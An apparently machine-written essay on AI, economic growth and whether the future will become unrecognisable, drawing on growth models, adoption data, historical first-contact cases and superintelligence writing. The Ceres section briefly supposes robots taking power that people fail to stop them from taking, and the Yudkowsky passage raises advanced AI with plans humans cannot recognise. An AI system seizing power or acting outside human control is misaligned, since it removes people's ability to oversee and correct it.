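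A hundred-million-fold gain is 100 to the fourth power, so computing improved a hundred-fold four times in a row without any visible change in the growth rate. This is probably the best evidence against the smartphone argument's assumption that a large enough gain must transform everything. But Jones thinks growth might have slowed without these inventions, so we can't conclude that they did nothing. Income per person is also a poor measure of new kinds of goods.

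Jones and Tonetti estimate what would have happened to American business productivity if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks. (Productivity here means output beyond what extra workers and equipment account for.) They find that at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would have disappeared. If they are right, improving machines at the tasks they already do matters much less than enabling them to do more of the tasks.

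Their evidence is shaky, because no statistical office records which tasks machines have taken over. They asked ChatGPT's research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how automated each was in different years. They call this a "heroic measurement". In their main estimate, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If ChatGPT's rate of automation is twice the true rate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

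They then simulate two scenarios. If automation continues as it has in American business generally, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been at a constant growth rate (19% in an earlier draft by Jones and Tonetti). If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 (13% in a talk Jones gave about a month later). Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless there are essential tasks that machines can never do. This result shows how much depends on the last few weak links, though it isn't a serious prediction.

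Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. But he argues that the change will take decades, as it has for self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after the races that first showed they could work.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement about AI and growth to the importance economists give to weak links. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), a reply to Jones on a personal blog, shows that the two sides can disagree while using the same model. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because he thinks robots will be able to do general physical work by about 2030. Jones expects some tasks to resist automation for decades, such as rewiring an old building or looking after a person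 with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor expects machines to outdo people by 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth needs.

His claim that σ also stops mattering once the weak links aren't human labour is too strong. He expects energy to limit growth after 2030, and how far the economy can manage with less energy still depends on σ. But he is right that the main disagreement is about dates, especially for robots. If general-purpose robots are still rare in the early 2030s, that will count heavily against his forecast.

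### Hundred-fold gains in AI so far

AI has already made at least two gains of more than a hundred-fold, so we can check how much they changed. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. At a 50% success rate, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a roughly 200-fold gain in three years. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered recent estimates by up to 20%, too little to bring the gain below a hundred-fold. For a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, METR could estimate only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, because its tasks don't reliably measure longer horizons.

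Prices have fallen just as fast. According to Stanford University's AI Index, the cost of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (words or parts of words) between November 2022 and October 2024. That is a nearly 290-fold drop, but by then most people wanted a better model.

Adoption has been much slower. Fewer than 4% of American firms told the Census Bureau in late 2023 that they used AI. The bureau later asked a broader question, and the share who said yes rose from 18% to 22% in the eight months to mid-2026. That share can't rise a hundred-fold from 22%, and it doesn't measure how much each firm uses AI. A firm may count as a user because one employee edits emails with a chatbot.

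Software is a better place to look for large effects, because programmers took up AI early and leave detailed records of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next. The table gives their estimates for developers who had adopted all three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

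| Measure of output | Multiple of its previous level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues think the gain shrinks because people still have to review the code and decide when a product is ready, and they estimate σ between AI's output and human effort at 0.25. As a rough check, Amdahl's law implies that if writing code became 17.3 times faster and releases rose 1.3 times, writing code was about a quarter of the work behind a release, which seems plausible. Infinitely fast coding would then have raised releases only 1.32 times, so programmers would already have nearly all the benefit that faster coding alone can bring. However, the 17.3 figure is based on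 lines of code, which may overstate the gain in speed because AI tools may write longer programs.

The gain shrinks again when the software reaches the public. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps overall but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. More of the new apps failed to attract even a small audience. The extra apps might be bad, or good ones might take a long time to attract users, and we can't tell which from the data.

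Their method compares people who chose to use AI with people who hadn't, so the adopters may have become busier even without it. It also misses software that companies write for their own use. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) finds an even smaller gain with a different method. It looks for signs of AI in code from 160,000 developers, and estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States and that this has raised code contributions by 3.6%. The gain is probably smaller because it is averaged over all programmers, including those who hardly use AI.

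It is early to judge AI's effects. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* warns that lasting effects would likely take years to appear in economic data, as they did with earlier technologies. Electricity is the usual example. American factories began installing electric motors in the 1880s, but Rinehart (2026), in testimony to a Senate committee, dates the end of the changeover to the 1940s. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with one big motor that turned the same shafts and belts. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and laid out the whole building around the work. Factory layout had limited the gains until then, and changing it took several decades.

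### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar course. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they divide technical change into invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review one another's work, gives the example of a new language model. Building the model is invention, turning it into a better tool for legal research is innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool is diffusion. A hundred-fold gain in invention does not make law firms change how they work a hundred times faster.

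Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, such as in medicine. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan also emphasises the large gap between models and products. A model can score well on a test without being useful to anybody. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge, with controlling AI taking up a growing part of each job.

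A technology can be "normal" in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense and still have large, unpredictable effects. In their later guide on the AI as Normal Technology site, they say that powerful technologies, from cars to social media, have had social effects that people couldn't predict from the technology alone. The spread of AI companions surprised most observers, for example, while the wave of AI election manipulation that many people predicted has not arrived. Electricity was also a normal technology in their sense, and almost everything that baffles the schoolteacher from 1820 runs on it. They could therefore be right about the pace of change, and the future could still become unrecognisable, only more slowly.

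*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to them, accepts that institutions may be slow to adopt AI but argues that this is a fact about institutions, and that a slow change could still be completely different in kind from earlier ones. That is fair, but anyone who wants to know what 2035 will be like needs facts about institutions too.

The same reply uses chess to question whether people will keep a useful role. For years after Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, a person working with a computer could beat a computer alone. By around 2013 the human partner no longer helped. So a human step can go from being an advantage to being a bottleneck, and whoever removes it then wins. However, chess is unusually easy to automate because the computer has complete information and doesn't need a licence, a budget or a patient's consent.

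AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes a more direct objection. AI Futures expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and to become capable enough that today's claims about what it can't do no longer apply. Jones and Tonetti's model has a loop of this kind, in which automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation, but removing the weak links still takes about forty years in their fast simulation. AI Futures' forecast requires the loop to get past its own slow steps far sooner.

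Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, suggests a way to tell who is right. AI is continuing the pattern of earlier technologies if labour markets, schools and courts adapt to it within years, and breaking that pattern if it overwhelms them within months. So far, the Census figures fit the first description, but they mostly reflect firms' use of AI that still needs a lot of supervision.

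### A technology that takes over the slow steps

In *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, on his blog Second Thoughts, the software engineer Steve Newman gives the strongest answer to the bottleneck argument. He accepts that regulation, politics and slow adoption will delay AI's effects, and he often writes that people overestimate what AI will do in the next few years. But he thinks bottlenecks last only as long as people are more adaptable than machines.

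A power loom could weave but couldn't keep accounts, so weavers who lost their jobs could move to work that no machine did yet. Newman thinks AI may become the first technology that adapts to new work faster than people do. Suppose a bookkeeper loses her job and needs two years to train as an electrician. If machines take five years to learn the trade, she gets three years of work from her training. If they take eighteen months, the job is gone before she qualifies, and so is any job she might train for next.

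In terms of Amdahl's law, earlier inventions raised s, the speed of the improved steps, while p, the share of the work improved, stayed well below 100%. The technology Newman describes would bring p to 100%. Speeding up 99% of the work 10,000-fold makes the whole 99 times faster, while speeding up the last 1% as well makes it 10,000 times faster. This is why Newman can agree with the sceptics about the present and still expect an "Unrecognizable Age" within about fifty years. He thinks such an age would need AI that can do nearly anything people can, robots that come close to that in physical work, and better materials and manufacturing.

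One of Newman's readers doubts that AI is becoming more adaptable at all. The reader's father wanted to transcribe handwritten documents. One model produced gibberish and a later one did the job well, but nobody had taught the first model to do better, and the father had to wait for a company to release a new one. This may not matter much to an employer, since the machine does the job either way, but it matters for Newman's threshold because new models take many months and a lot of data to build, and some trades leave few records to learn from.

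### Ten thousand robots on Ceres

Newman illustrates his argument with Ceres, an asteroid about 590 miles wide. In 2055 a trillion-dollar project lands 10,000 advanced robots there, with all the equipment they need to mine and manufacture. The robots double their numbers and equipment every year, reaching about 10 million robots in 2065. Better technology then cuts the doubling time to six months, and by 2075 there are ten trillion. Ten trillion digital minds also work on research, which Newman estimates is a million times the present human effort. Ceres has no planning permits and no workers who fear for their jobs, so the usual obstacles to change don't apply.

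The arithmetic is right, since 10,000 × 2^30 is about 10.7 trillion. The result depends almost entirely on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 20 years | Robots in 2075 |
|---|---|---|
| One year, then six months (Newman) | 30 | 10.7 trillion |
| One year throughout | 20 | 10.5 billion |
| Two years | 10 | 10 million |
| Three years | 6.7 | 1 million |
| Seven years | 2.9 | 72,000 |

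China's economy took about seven years to double when it was growing by 10% a year. Nothing in physics rules out Newman's much faster rate, and some bacteria double in twenty minutes. But unlike bacteria, the project would have to make computer chips, and a modern chip factory takes years to build even with suppliers around the world. With a doubling time of three years, the project would have produced only a hundred-fold gain by 2075, with about as many robots as a large city has people.

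Ceres has plenty of material for ten trillion robots. Even if each robot and its share of the factories weighed 1,000 tonnes, together they would use only about 1% of Ceres. But all the sunlight that falls on Ceres would give each robot only about 12 watts, barely enough for a bright LED bulb, which is presumably why Newman gives them fusion power.

Even with fusion power, the robots would have to get rid of their heat. Suppose each robot, together with a digital mind and a share of the factories, used one kilowatt, roughly what a single advanced AI chip draws today. All of that power would end up as heat, which an asteroid in space can lose only by radiating it. To radiate that much, the surface of Ceres would have to be at about 240°C. The robots could build huge radiators in orbit or run on much less power, but either would slow the doubling, even with the human bottlenecks gone.

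The most important assumption may be that the robots can make everything they need. Suppose they can make all but one kilogram of each robot, perhaps the chips, and the rest has to come from Earth. Ten trillion robots would then need about 10 billion tonnes of chips, nearly as much as all the world's ships carry in a year, and rockets would have to deliver them. Newman needs p to be 100%, because even at 99.9% the colony could grow only as fast as the deliveries arrived.

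None of this refutes him, since he offers the scenario only as an illustration and expects reality to be messier. A million robots and a million digital researchers would still be an extraordinary achievement. His general point also holds, because a machine that can learn any job is much more likely to remove bottlenecks than a faster computer or a cheaper lamp.

Ceres is a convenient example, however, because nobody lives there. Medicines and machines designed on the asteroid would have to be used on Earth, where people still own the land, vote on the rules and take months to recover from an operation. The robots might be able to work around these limits or ignore them, but only if people had given them that power or failed to stop them from taking it. Otherwise, Ceres could be unrecognisable by 2075 while people on Earth still wait for planning permission to extend their homes.

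## What a visitor from the past could understand

A smartphone does many separate things, so we can ask which of them somebody from the past could not understand and which would only surprise them. To make the test a little harder, suppose the schoolteacher comes from 1800 instead of 1820. She is well read and has a patient host.

### The phone, part by part

Taken one at a time, most of the phone's functions resemble something she already knows.

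| What the phone does | What she knows in 1800 | What is new to her |
|---|---|---|
| Sends messages | Letters, and the French telegraph towers | Anyone can send one, from nearly anywhere |
| Takes pictures | The camera obscura, a box whose lens throws an image onto paper | The image stays when the light has gone |
| Answers questions | The *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, then 18 volumes | It fits in a pocket, and strangers keep rewriting it |
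| Plays music | Barrel organs | It repeats one singer's performance on one particular night |
| Shows her position on a map | Sea charts and the marine chronometer | She needs no instruments or sums |
| Runs without a fire, spring or weight | Alessandro Volta's battery, announced that year | It lasts all day, and she can refill it from the wall |

The phone's map would be easy to explain to a visitor from 1800. A ship's captain at that time could find his longitude by comparing local noon with a clock set to Greenwich time. Navigation satellites also carry clocks. Each one broadcasts the time, and the phone works out its distance from each satellite by how late the signal arrives. Astronomers in 1800 already knew that light takes about eight minutes to arrive from the Sun, so the idea of a delayed signal would be familiar. Newton had also explained why a satellite stays up, using the example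 of a cannonball fired fast enough to circle the Earth.

Some messages travelled faster than people even before the electric telegraph. Beacon fires had carried simple warnings since antiquity, and the French government's signal towers had carried messages since the 1790s. Invention & Technology's *Network Revolutions* credits the electric telegraph with separating information from physical transport, but both of these systems had already done so.

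The visitor lacks at least three ideas: radio waves, semiconductors and the stored program. Radio may be the easiest. In 1800 the astronomer William Herschel reported that a thermometer placed just beyond the red end of a spectrum warmed up, although he could see no light there. Her host can describe the phone as a lamp that flashes in a colour nobody can see and that shines through walls. This description is accurate, though it leaves out how electricity produces the flashes.

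Semiconductors would be harder for the visitor to understand. A transistor is a switch that lets one electrical signal control another, much as water rising in one channel could lift a float and open a sluice in the next. She could watch a few dozen sluices add two small numbers, then try to imagine around 20 billion such switches on a chip the size of a fingernail. But explaining why silicon can act as a switch would require quantum mechanics, which physicists worked out only in the 1920s.

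The visitor could begin to understand the stored program by comparing the phone to a doll. By 1774 the Jaquet-Droz family, Swiss watchmakers, had built a mechanical boy that dipped a quill in ink and wrote any text of up to 40 characters, which an operator set on a wheel inside it. The phone also follows instructions, but it keeps them in the same memory as its letters and pictures, so someone can send it new instructions, such as a program for playing chess, as easily as a letter.

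No one in 1800 could have foreseen the phone as a whole, but some of its parts were easier to foresee than they seem. By 1802 Thomas Wedgwood had printed images on paper coated with silver salts, though he couldn't stop them from darkening.

The schoolteacher could learn how the chip works, since everyone who designs chips once knew less than she does. A student with good school mathematics can learn the physics of a transistor in about three years at university. She would need longer because she would have to learn the school mathematics first, so "could soon learn" is a stretch for this part. She might learn the rest in a few weeks.

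A visitor from the past could find her way around a phone, but she would probably have more trouble with the customs that surround it. She would not know that she can ignore a call from a stranger, that reading a friend's message without replying might hurt the friend, or that a polite caller who says he is from her bank may be a thief.

### Ford, Bell and Edison come back

In *The ARPANET after twenty years* (*American Scientist*, 1989), the computer scientist Peter Denning makes a similar point about the research network from which the internet developed. The network had grown 15,000-fold, from four nodes to more than 60,000, but Denning argues that its significance lies in how it changed human practices.

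He illustrates this by imagining the return of three inventors. *Tipping points of widespread adoption*, a reader's notes on the article, reproduces the passages. Henry Ford would see that cars still have four wheels, a steering wheel and usually an engine at the front. He would be much more surprised by motorways, rush hours and families with several cars. Alexander Graham Bell would recognise the handset and the exchange, but not telemarketing, electronic money transfers or telephone pornography. Thomas Edison would find the bulbs and generators familiar, but he would be astonished that whole countries depend totally on electricity.

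Some of Denning's examples are unconvincing. He expects annual sales of millions of cars to surprise Ford, whose own company sold nearly two million in 1923. He also expects the radio industry to surprise Edison, who lived until 1931, when about 40% of American homes had a radio. The examples would be more convincing if the inventors came straight from the years of their inventions.

The devices have also changed since 1989. Someone would now have to tell Bell that the flat piece of glass is a telephone. He would then understand what it was for, but he might never understand why someone would let it ring and then type a reply.

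The reader who took the notes suggests that practices change when a technology becomes cheap and reliable enough for ordinary people. If so, a visitor's surprise may have little to do with how much the device has improved. For example, telephones with poor sound in every house change a town more than a single clear one in the mayor's office.

### Ishi in San Francisco

Some people have crossed large gaps in technology within their own lifetimes. The best-known case is a man called Ishi, who was found starving in a corral near Oroville, California, in August 1911. Settlers had killed most of his people, the Yahi, and he had spent about forty years in hiding with a few relatives, all of whom had since died.

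Saxton Pope, a surgeon who became Ishi's doctor and hunting companion, left the fullest account by a friend. According to *Hunting With Ishi* (Pope, 1974), a reprint of chapters from his 1923 book, Ishi refused food and water in the town jail because he expected the white men to kill him. This is the most extreme reaction in the story, and it had little to do with technology. It ended when the anthropologist Thomas Waterman, reading from a list of words in a related dialect, said "pine wood" and tapped the frame of the bed.

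Waterman took him to live at the university's museum in San Francisco, where he worked as a janitor and quickly became expert with the saw, file, vice and axe. He appreciated matches, though he was proud that he could light a fire with two sticks in under two minutes. After three years his friends took him back to his own country, and Pope reports that he did not want to stay, partly because he liked the white man's ways and partly because it was full of the spirits of the dead. He died of tuberculosis in 1916.

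People seem to have troubled Ishi more than machines did. Jace Weaver, a scholar of Native American studies, says in BackStory's *Ishi, The Survivor* that Ishi hated crowds and being touched. He learned to shake hands politely but never offered his hand first. According to FoundSF's *Ishi*, when somebody showed him an aeroplane, he asked only whether there was a white man up there. It is unclear whether he was amused, impressed or neither. Docent Council's *surviving in another modern world* (2014), citing Theodora Kroeber's 1961 biography, says the city overwhelmed him at first.

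The evidence has serious weaknesses. Theodora Kroeber never met Ishi. Her husband Alfred, the anthropologist who took charge of Ishi, vividly described him stepping off the ferry into the glare of electric lights, but the Anderson Valley Advertiser points out that Alfred wasn't there. Alfred also had a professional interest in making the gap look as wide as possible. In a newspaper report reproduced in the Docent Council's *Alfred Kroeber, Professor Anthropology & Ishi* (2011), he called Ishi "the most uncontaminated aboriginal in the known world today". Pope also writes that civilisation had never touched Ishi, but by Pope's own account ranchers had taken over Ishi's country, and herders suspected hidden Indians of taking their sheep.

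Accounts of Ishi's name differ. According to Sutro Forest's *Ishi* (2016), which reprints a newspaper article from his first days in the city, "Ishi" was a title meaning "man". Pope says that it meant "strong and straight one" and that Ishi's elders had called him by it.

Ishi also had few choices. The American government treated him as its ward. According to KALW, a Bay Area radio station, the government's Indian bureau let Kroeber keep him instead of allowing him to live on a reservation. Researchers measured, weighed and questioned him for the rest of his life. Nearly everyone who recorded that he was happy had housed, employed or studied him.

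Ishi's actions are better evidence of what he understood than other people's accounts of his feelings. He learned to use the tools and held a job. According to ICT's *Native History Ishi Emerges From Mountains and Enters the White World*, he also kept using traditional medicines when he thought they worked better than Western ones. He probably couldn't have made such choices without understanding his surroundings.

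### New Guinea and Japan

In the 1930s the Australian gold prospector Michael Leahy and his brothers walked into the highlands of New Guinea, where about a million people lived without metal or writing. Leahy kept diaries and shot film. For their documentary *First Contact* (1983), Bob Connolly and Robin Anderson interviewed highlanders who remembered his arrival.

Many highlanders had taken the white men for spirits of the dead, and some thought they recognised relatives among the coastal men who carried the baggage. Then somebody spied on a white man relieving himself, and others went to inspect the excrement. They concluded that his skin might be different, but his excrement was like theirs. The first aeroplanes terrified people, but they soon came to expect them, because the planes brought the shells that the Leahys used as payment and that highlanders already prized.

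By the 1950s highlanders were growing coffee for export. In 1980 Iambakey Okuk, who was born in the highlands about ten years after the Leahys arrived, became deputy prime minister of Papua New Guinea. The society changed quickly, but individuals had decades to adapt, and Okuk had grown up with schools and money.

The highlanders' bafflement is hard to separate from their fear of guns. The Leahys shot pigs to show what a rifle could do, and they shot people too. Nobody recorded the highlanders' memories until half a century later, and missionaries had spent much of that time teaching them a different view of spirits.

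In December 1871 the Japanese government sent the Iwakura mission, made up of about fifty officials and a similar number of students, on a tour of the United States and Europe that lasted until September 1873. The mission's secretary, Kume Kunitake, published a five-volume account in 1878. He described mills, mines, sewers and parliaments in great detail, and seems to have understood most of the machinery. The strangest thing to him was the way men and women behaved towards each other, especially the deference that husbands showed their wives in public.

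Kume also judged that most of the wealth he saw in Europe dated from after 1800 and had taken only about forty years to build, which suggested that Japan could catch up. By the late 1890s Japan was exporting more cotton yarn than it imported.

These visitors already had some knowledge of Western science and technology. Japanese scholars had read Dutch science books for generations, engineers in Kume's home domain had built a working model locomotive in 1855, and one of the mission's leaders had studied in London. Kume was writing for a government that wanted reform, after Western warships had forced Japan to sign unequal treaties, and his hosts chose which factories to show him. Even so, he is probably the closest of these witnesses to our schoolteacher, since he was an educated adult who wrote his own account of what puzzled him.

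### An American home in 1870, 1940 and today

In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon finds that the strangest changes inside the American home didn't come when technical gains were largest. This suggests that larger gains don't always make the world stranger.

In 1870 nearly every household carried its own water, burned wood or coal, and used an outdoor privy. By 1940 about 80% had electric light and 60% had their own flush toilet, and many had a refrigerator, a telephone and a car. Someone from today could live in a well-equipped flat of 1940 without much instruction. They would know how to use the bath, for example, though they would miss the television, the microwave and the internet.

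Yet computing improved far less in the first period than in the second. Nordhaus's figures show at least a twenty-billion-fold gain after the Second World War. Gordon likes to ask people whether they would rather give up every invention of the last ten years or so, or running water and indoor toilets, and he expects them to give up the recent inventions.

His critics mainly argue that he undercounts what is new. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, his colleague at Northwestern University, argues that economists designed their statistics for wheat and steel, and that these miss much of the benefit of free information. In one survey, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the median American would want about $17,500 to give up search engines for a year. People are bad at pricing things they have never had to buy, but the true value is unlikely to be close to zero, which is roughly what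 the statistics record for a free search.

Looking only at fixtures also misses changes in how people live. A visitor from 1940 would recognise a modern kitchen but might be surprised to see the husband cooking in it. A reader of Freddie deBoer's blog says people seldom mention birth control, though it transformed women's place in society by separating sex from childbearing. Another, who doubts Gordon's picture of stagnation, thinks the real revolution since the 1960s has been social and cultural. In 1940 about one in seven married American women had a job or was looking for one, compared with more than half now.

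### What stays the same

Even these visitors would recognise a family at dinner. In *New vs. Business-as-Usual Future*, a 2013 debate on the forum LessWrong, one participant argues that human experience hasn't fundamentally changed since the Roman Empire. Another agrees that love, loss, fear, ambition and friendship seem much the same in the oldest written records as they do today.

An opponent answers that the world has about 20 times as many people as in Roman times, and each produces about 20 times as much, so the world economy is about 400 times larger. People also live about three times as long, and most no longer farm. These figures are rough, but they suggest that total output has grown well over a hundred-fold since the Romans.

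Both sides are right about different things. One parent in the debate thinks he would grieve for a child as Charles Darwin did, but he is much less likely to have to. He also worries far less when his children are ill, so even ordinary days are different. Another participant points out that ancient friends often had to defend each other against violence, which he has never needed a friend to do. A third says that any two things look the same from far enough away. For example, "people still eat" is true of both Romans and astronauts, and hearing it would reassure the schoolteacher, but she still wouldn't know how to order lunch.

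The constancy may not last. People everywhere eat, age, raise children slowly and care what others think of them because their bodies and brains are much alike. Technology that changed bodies or brains could remove the similarities every visitor so far has relied on. The opponent in the LessWrong debate doubts that such changes would be more fundamental than earlier ones. He argues that people with greater intelligence would still have heads, use language, eat and have sex, and he can't see why a drug for lasting happiness should count as fundamental when a tripled lifespan does not.

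Such a drug may be a different case, because the schoolteacher makes sense of a stranger's wedding by knowing what jealousy and hope are like. If the guests had all switched off their jealousy, she would misread them, even if she understood the rest of the wedding. Her host could explain what they had done, but she could no longer use her own feelings as a guide.

So far, technology has made only small changes to people's bodies and desires. In a 2021 trial of the appetite-reducing drug semaglutide, people lost about 15% of their weight in 68 weeks, largely because they wanted less food, though they presumably still went out to dinner. If people could stop ageing or copy their memories into a new body, neither of which is possible yet, words such as "widow" and "inheritance" might need new meanings.

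### Known physics and the air conditioner

Nobody in 1800 knew the physical laws that make a phone work. Unlike the schoolteacher, we may already know all the laws that the devices of 2200 will use. The physicist Sean Carroll defends a similar claim in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021), that physicists completely understand the particles and forces that underlie everyday life, including biology, chemistry and technology.

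His confidence comes from the kind of theory physicists now use. Nothing in Newton's law of gravity showed where it would fail, so astronomers had to discover that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit. Modern quantum field theories specify the range of energies in which they should hold, and experiments have covered the range that matters in daily life.

An undiscovered particle is unlikely to change this. If it affected ordinary matter strongly enough to be useful, physicists could produce it by smashing ordinary matter together and would have noticed it by now. A new force that reaches further than a tenth of a millimetre would have to be weaker than gravity, and the gravitational pull between two people is far too weak for them to feel. Carroll thinks the pion, a short-lived particle discovered in 1947, was arguably the last discovery of new fundamental physics that anybody used in technology.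 Engineers have since found cleverer ways to use physics that was already known.

Carroll (2010) admits in *The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life Are Completely Understood* that physicists have often announced they were nearly finished and then been surprised. His own claim is narrower, since it leaves room for dark matter and a deeper theory. He also lists ways the claim could be wrong, such as a force that appears only when particles are arranged in a certain way, as they are in a brain.

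We also expect change, but expecting to be surprised doesn't tell anyone what the surprise will be.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, challenges any comfort we take from known physics with an example in *strong uncontainability*. Someone from the tenth century tries to guess how people in the twentieth century cool their houses. He might suggest building in a colder place or diverting a stream through the living room. He would not think of an air conditioner, and even an exact blueprint wouldn't help, because he doesn't know how pressure affects temperature or that electricity can drive a compressor. In the shorter version given by Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, people of the eleventh century see a sketch of the machine and don't recognise it as a good solution. Yudkowsky worries that an advanced AI could have plans that we would fail to recognise in the same way.

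The man from the tenth century could not have foreseen the air conditioner, but he could understand it if someone explained it. In Yudkowsky's own version, he wouldn't expect the design to work until someone told him the missing facts, and a good teacher could do that in an afternoon. The schoolteacher might need less help. The Scottish physician William Cullen had made ice in the 1750s by using a pump to evaporate ether, so a reader of scientific journals in 1800 could have made a fair guess at what the blueprint was for.

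Carroll's argument weakens the example further, because the man from the tenth century fails through ignorance of physical laws that we now know. *Strong uncontainability* concedes that some fields leave little room for surprise. For example, no agent, however clever, should be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals.

But, as Philip Anderson argued, people can know the laws and still miss what follows from them. In 1986 two physicists in Zurich found a ceramic that became superconducting at a higher temperature than any known metal. Almost nobody had expected it, and physicists still disagree about why it happens. A blueprint from 2200 might contain a dozen such materials without breaking any law we know. Carroll also says that understanding particles doesn't help much with psychology or economics, so a plan that depended on how people behave could surprise us even more easily.

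The air conditioner had effects that no one could have predicted from its blueprint. According to McGill University, Willis Carrier's first electric machine, installed in 1902, was meant to stop humid air from warping the paper at a Brooklyn printing works, and household units didn't arrive until the 1930s. Phoenix, Arizona, where summer afternoons regularly pass 40°C, then grew from about 65,000 people in 1940 to 1.6 million in 2020. Air conditioning was only one reason, but it's hard to imagine so many people moving there without it. Carrier understood his machine as well as anyone, but he had little reason to expect that it would help a desert city grow.

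## Whether faster or greater intelligence is different from better tools

Everything that has baffled a visitor so far, from the phone to the air conditioner, came from people with much the same kind of brain as the visitor, so somebody could explain it. A machine that thinks better than people might be different, because it could design things that nobody alive understands. Earlier tools such as the telegraph did not design their successors, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes AI in *Import AI 458* (2026) as a tool for advancing science that may become independent and smart enough to develop its own.

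In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and can also do intellectual work that people can't do in practice. Speed and number look like differences in degree, since each multiplies something people already have. Quality is harder to classify, because it isn't clear what it would multiply.

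### Speed

*On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) repeats Bostrom's example of a copy of a human brain that runs 10,000 times faster than the original and could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times the original speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. The arithmetic is about right, since four hours multiplied by 10,000 is about four and a half years.

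Bostrom writes that to a mind running at 10,000 times human speed, a friend's dropped teacup would sink towards the carpet for several hours, giving the mind time to order a replacement. The fall would seem to last closer to an hour and a quarter, because a cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall a metre. If the new cup came the next day, the mind would have waited 27 years in its own time.

An ordinary person with enough time could do anything that a faster thinker of the same ability could, so speed alone is a difference in degree. But when there is a deadline, speed can determine whether the work is finished in time to be useful. If a bridge opens tomorrow, an engineer who needs a month to find its flaw will be too late, while one who works a hundred times faster would find it the same day.

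Claims about how fast machines think depend heavily on what people measure. In 2009 Bostrom wrote that an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* explains why this doesn't make an AI model a million times faster than a person. A chip's clock ticks about a billion times a second, but a typical language model does around 200 large multiplications, one after another, for each token. If each multiplication takes at least 100 microseconds, a token takes at least 20 milliseconds, so the model produces at most 50 tokens a second, perhaps ten times as fast as a person reads.

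That estimate is now old. By late 2024 the chip maker Cerebras was running a mid-sized model at more than 2,000 tokens a second. Developers can also run fewer copies of a model to make each one faster. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner estimates that a company could go from about 5 times human speed to about 100 times by cutting the number of automated researchers it runs to a million.

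### A century in ten years

If research sped up, it would affect people who think no faster than before. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine the discoveries, inventions and political changes of 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. In their scenario, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific happens in late 1925, the Second World War lasts about seven months, and people walk on the Moon in mid-1929.

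If the Cuban missile crisis had unfolded ten times faster, it would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had needed to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a far riskier course.

If everything sped up tenfold, including brains, ships and clocks, nobody would notice. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, but Kennedy would fit thirteen days of thinking into them, and history would take the same course. The danger comes when technology speeds up but people and their institutions do not. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to technology changing at its historical pace while everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They also point out that many institutions have fixed schedules.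 A president elected for four years would face about forty years' worth of new technology in one term.

The picture of people who are hardly ever awake is more accurate. Faster research would not by itself make Soviet freighters cross the Atlantic in a day, so a crisis over ships would still take about as long. But crises caused by new technology might come ten times as often, and several could overlap.

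MacAskill and Moorhouse argue from growth rates that something like this will happen. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the work each unit of it can do at a given level of ability grows about tenfold a year. Together these would let AI research effort grow 25-fold a year. Suppose AI companies one day run the equivalent of 100,000 human researchers, a hundredth of the roughly ten million real ones. At that growth rate, AI research effort would match human effort in about 17 months and then keep growing.

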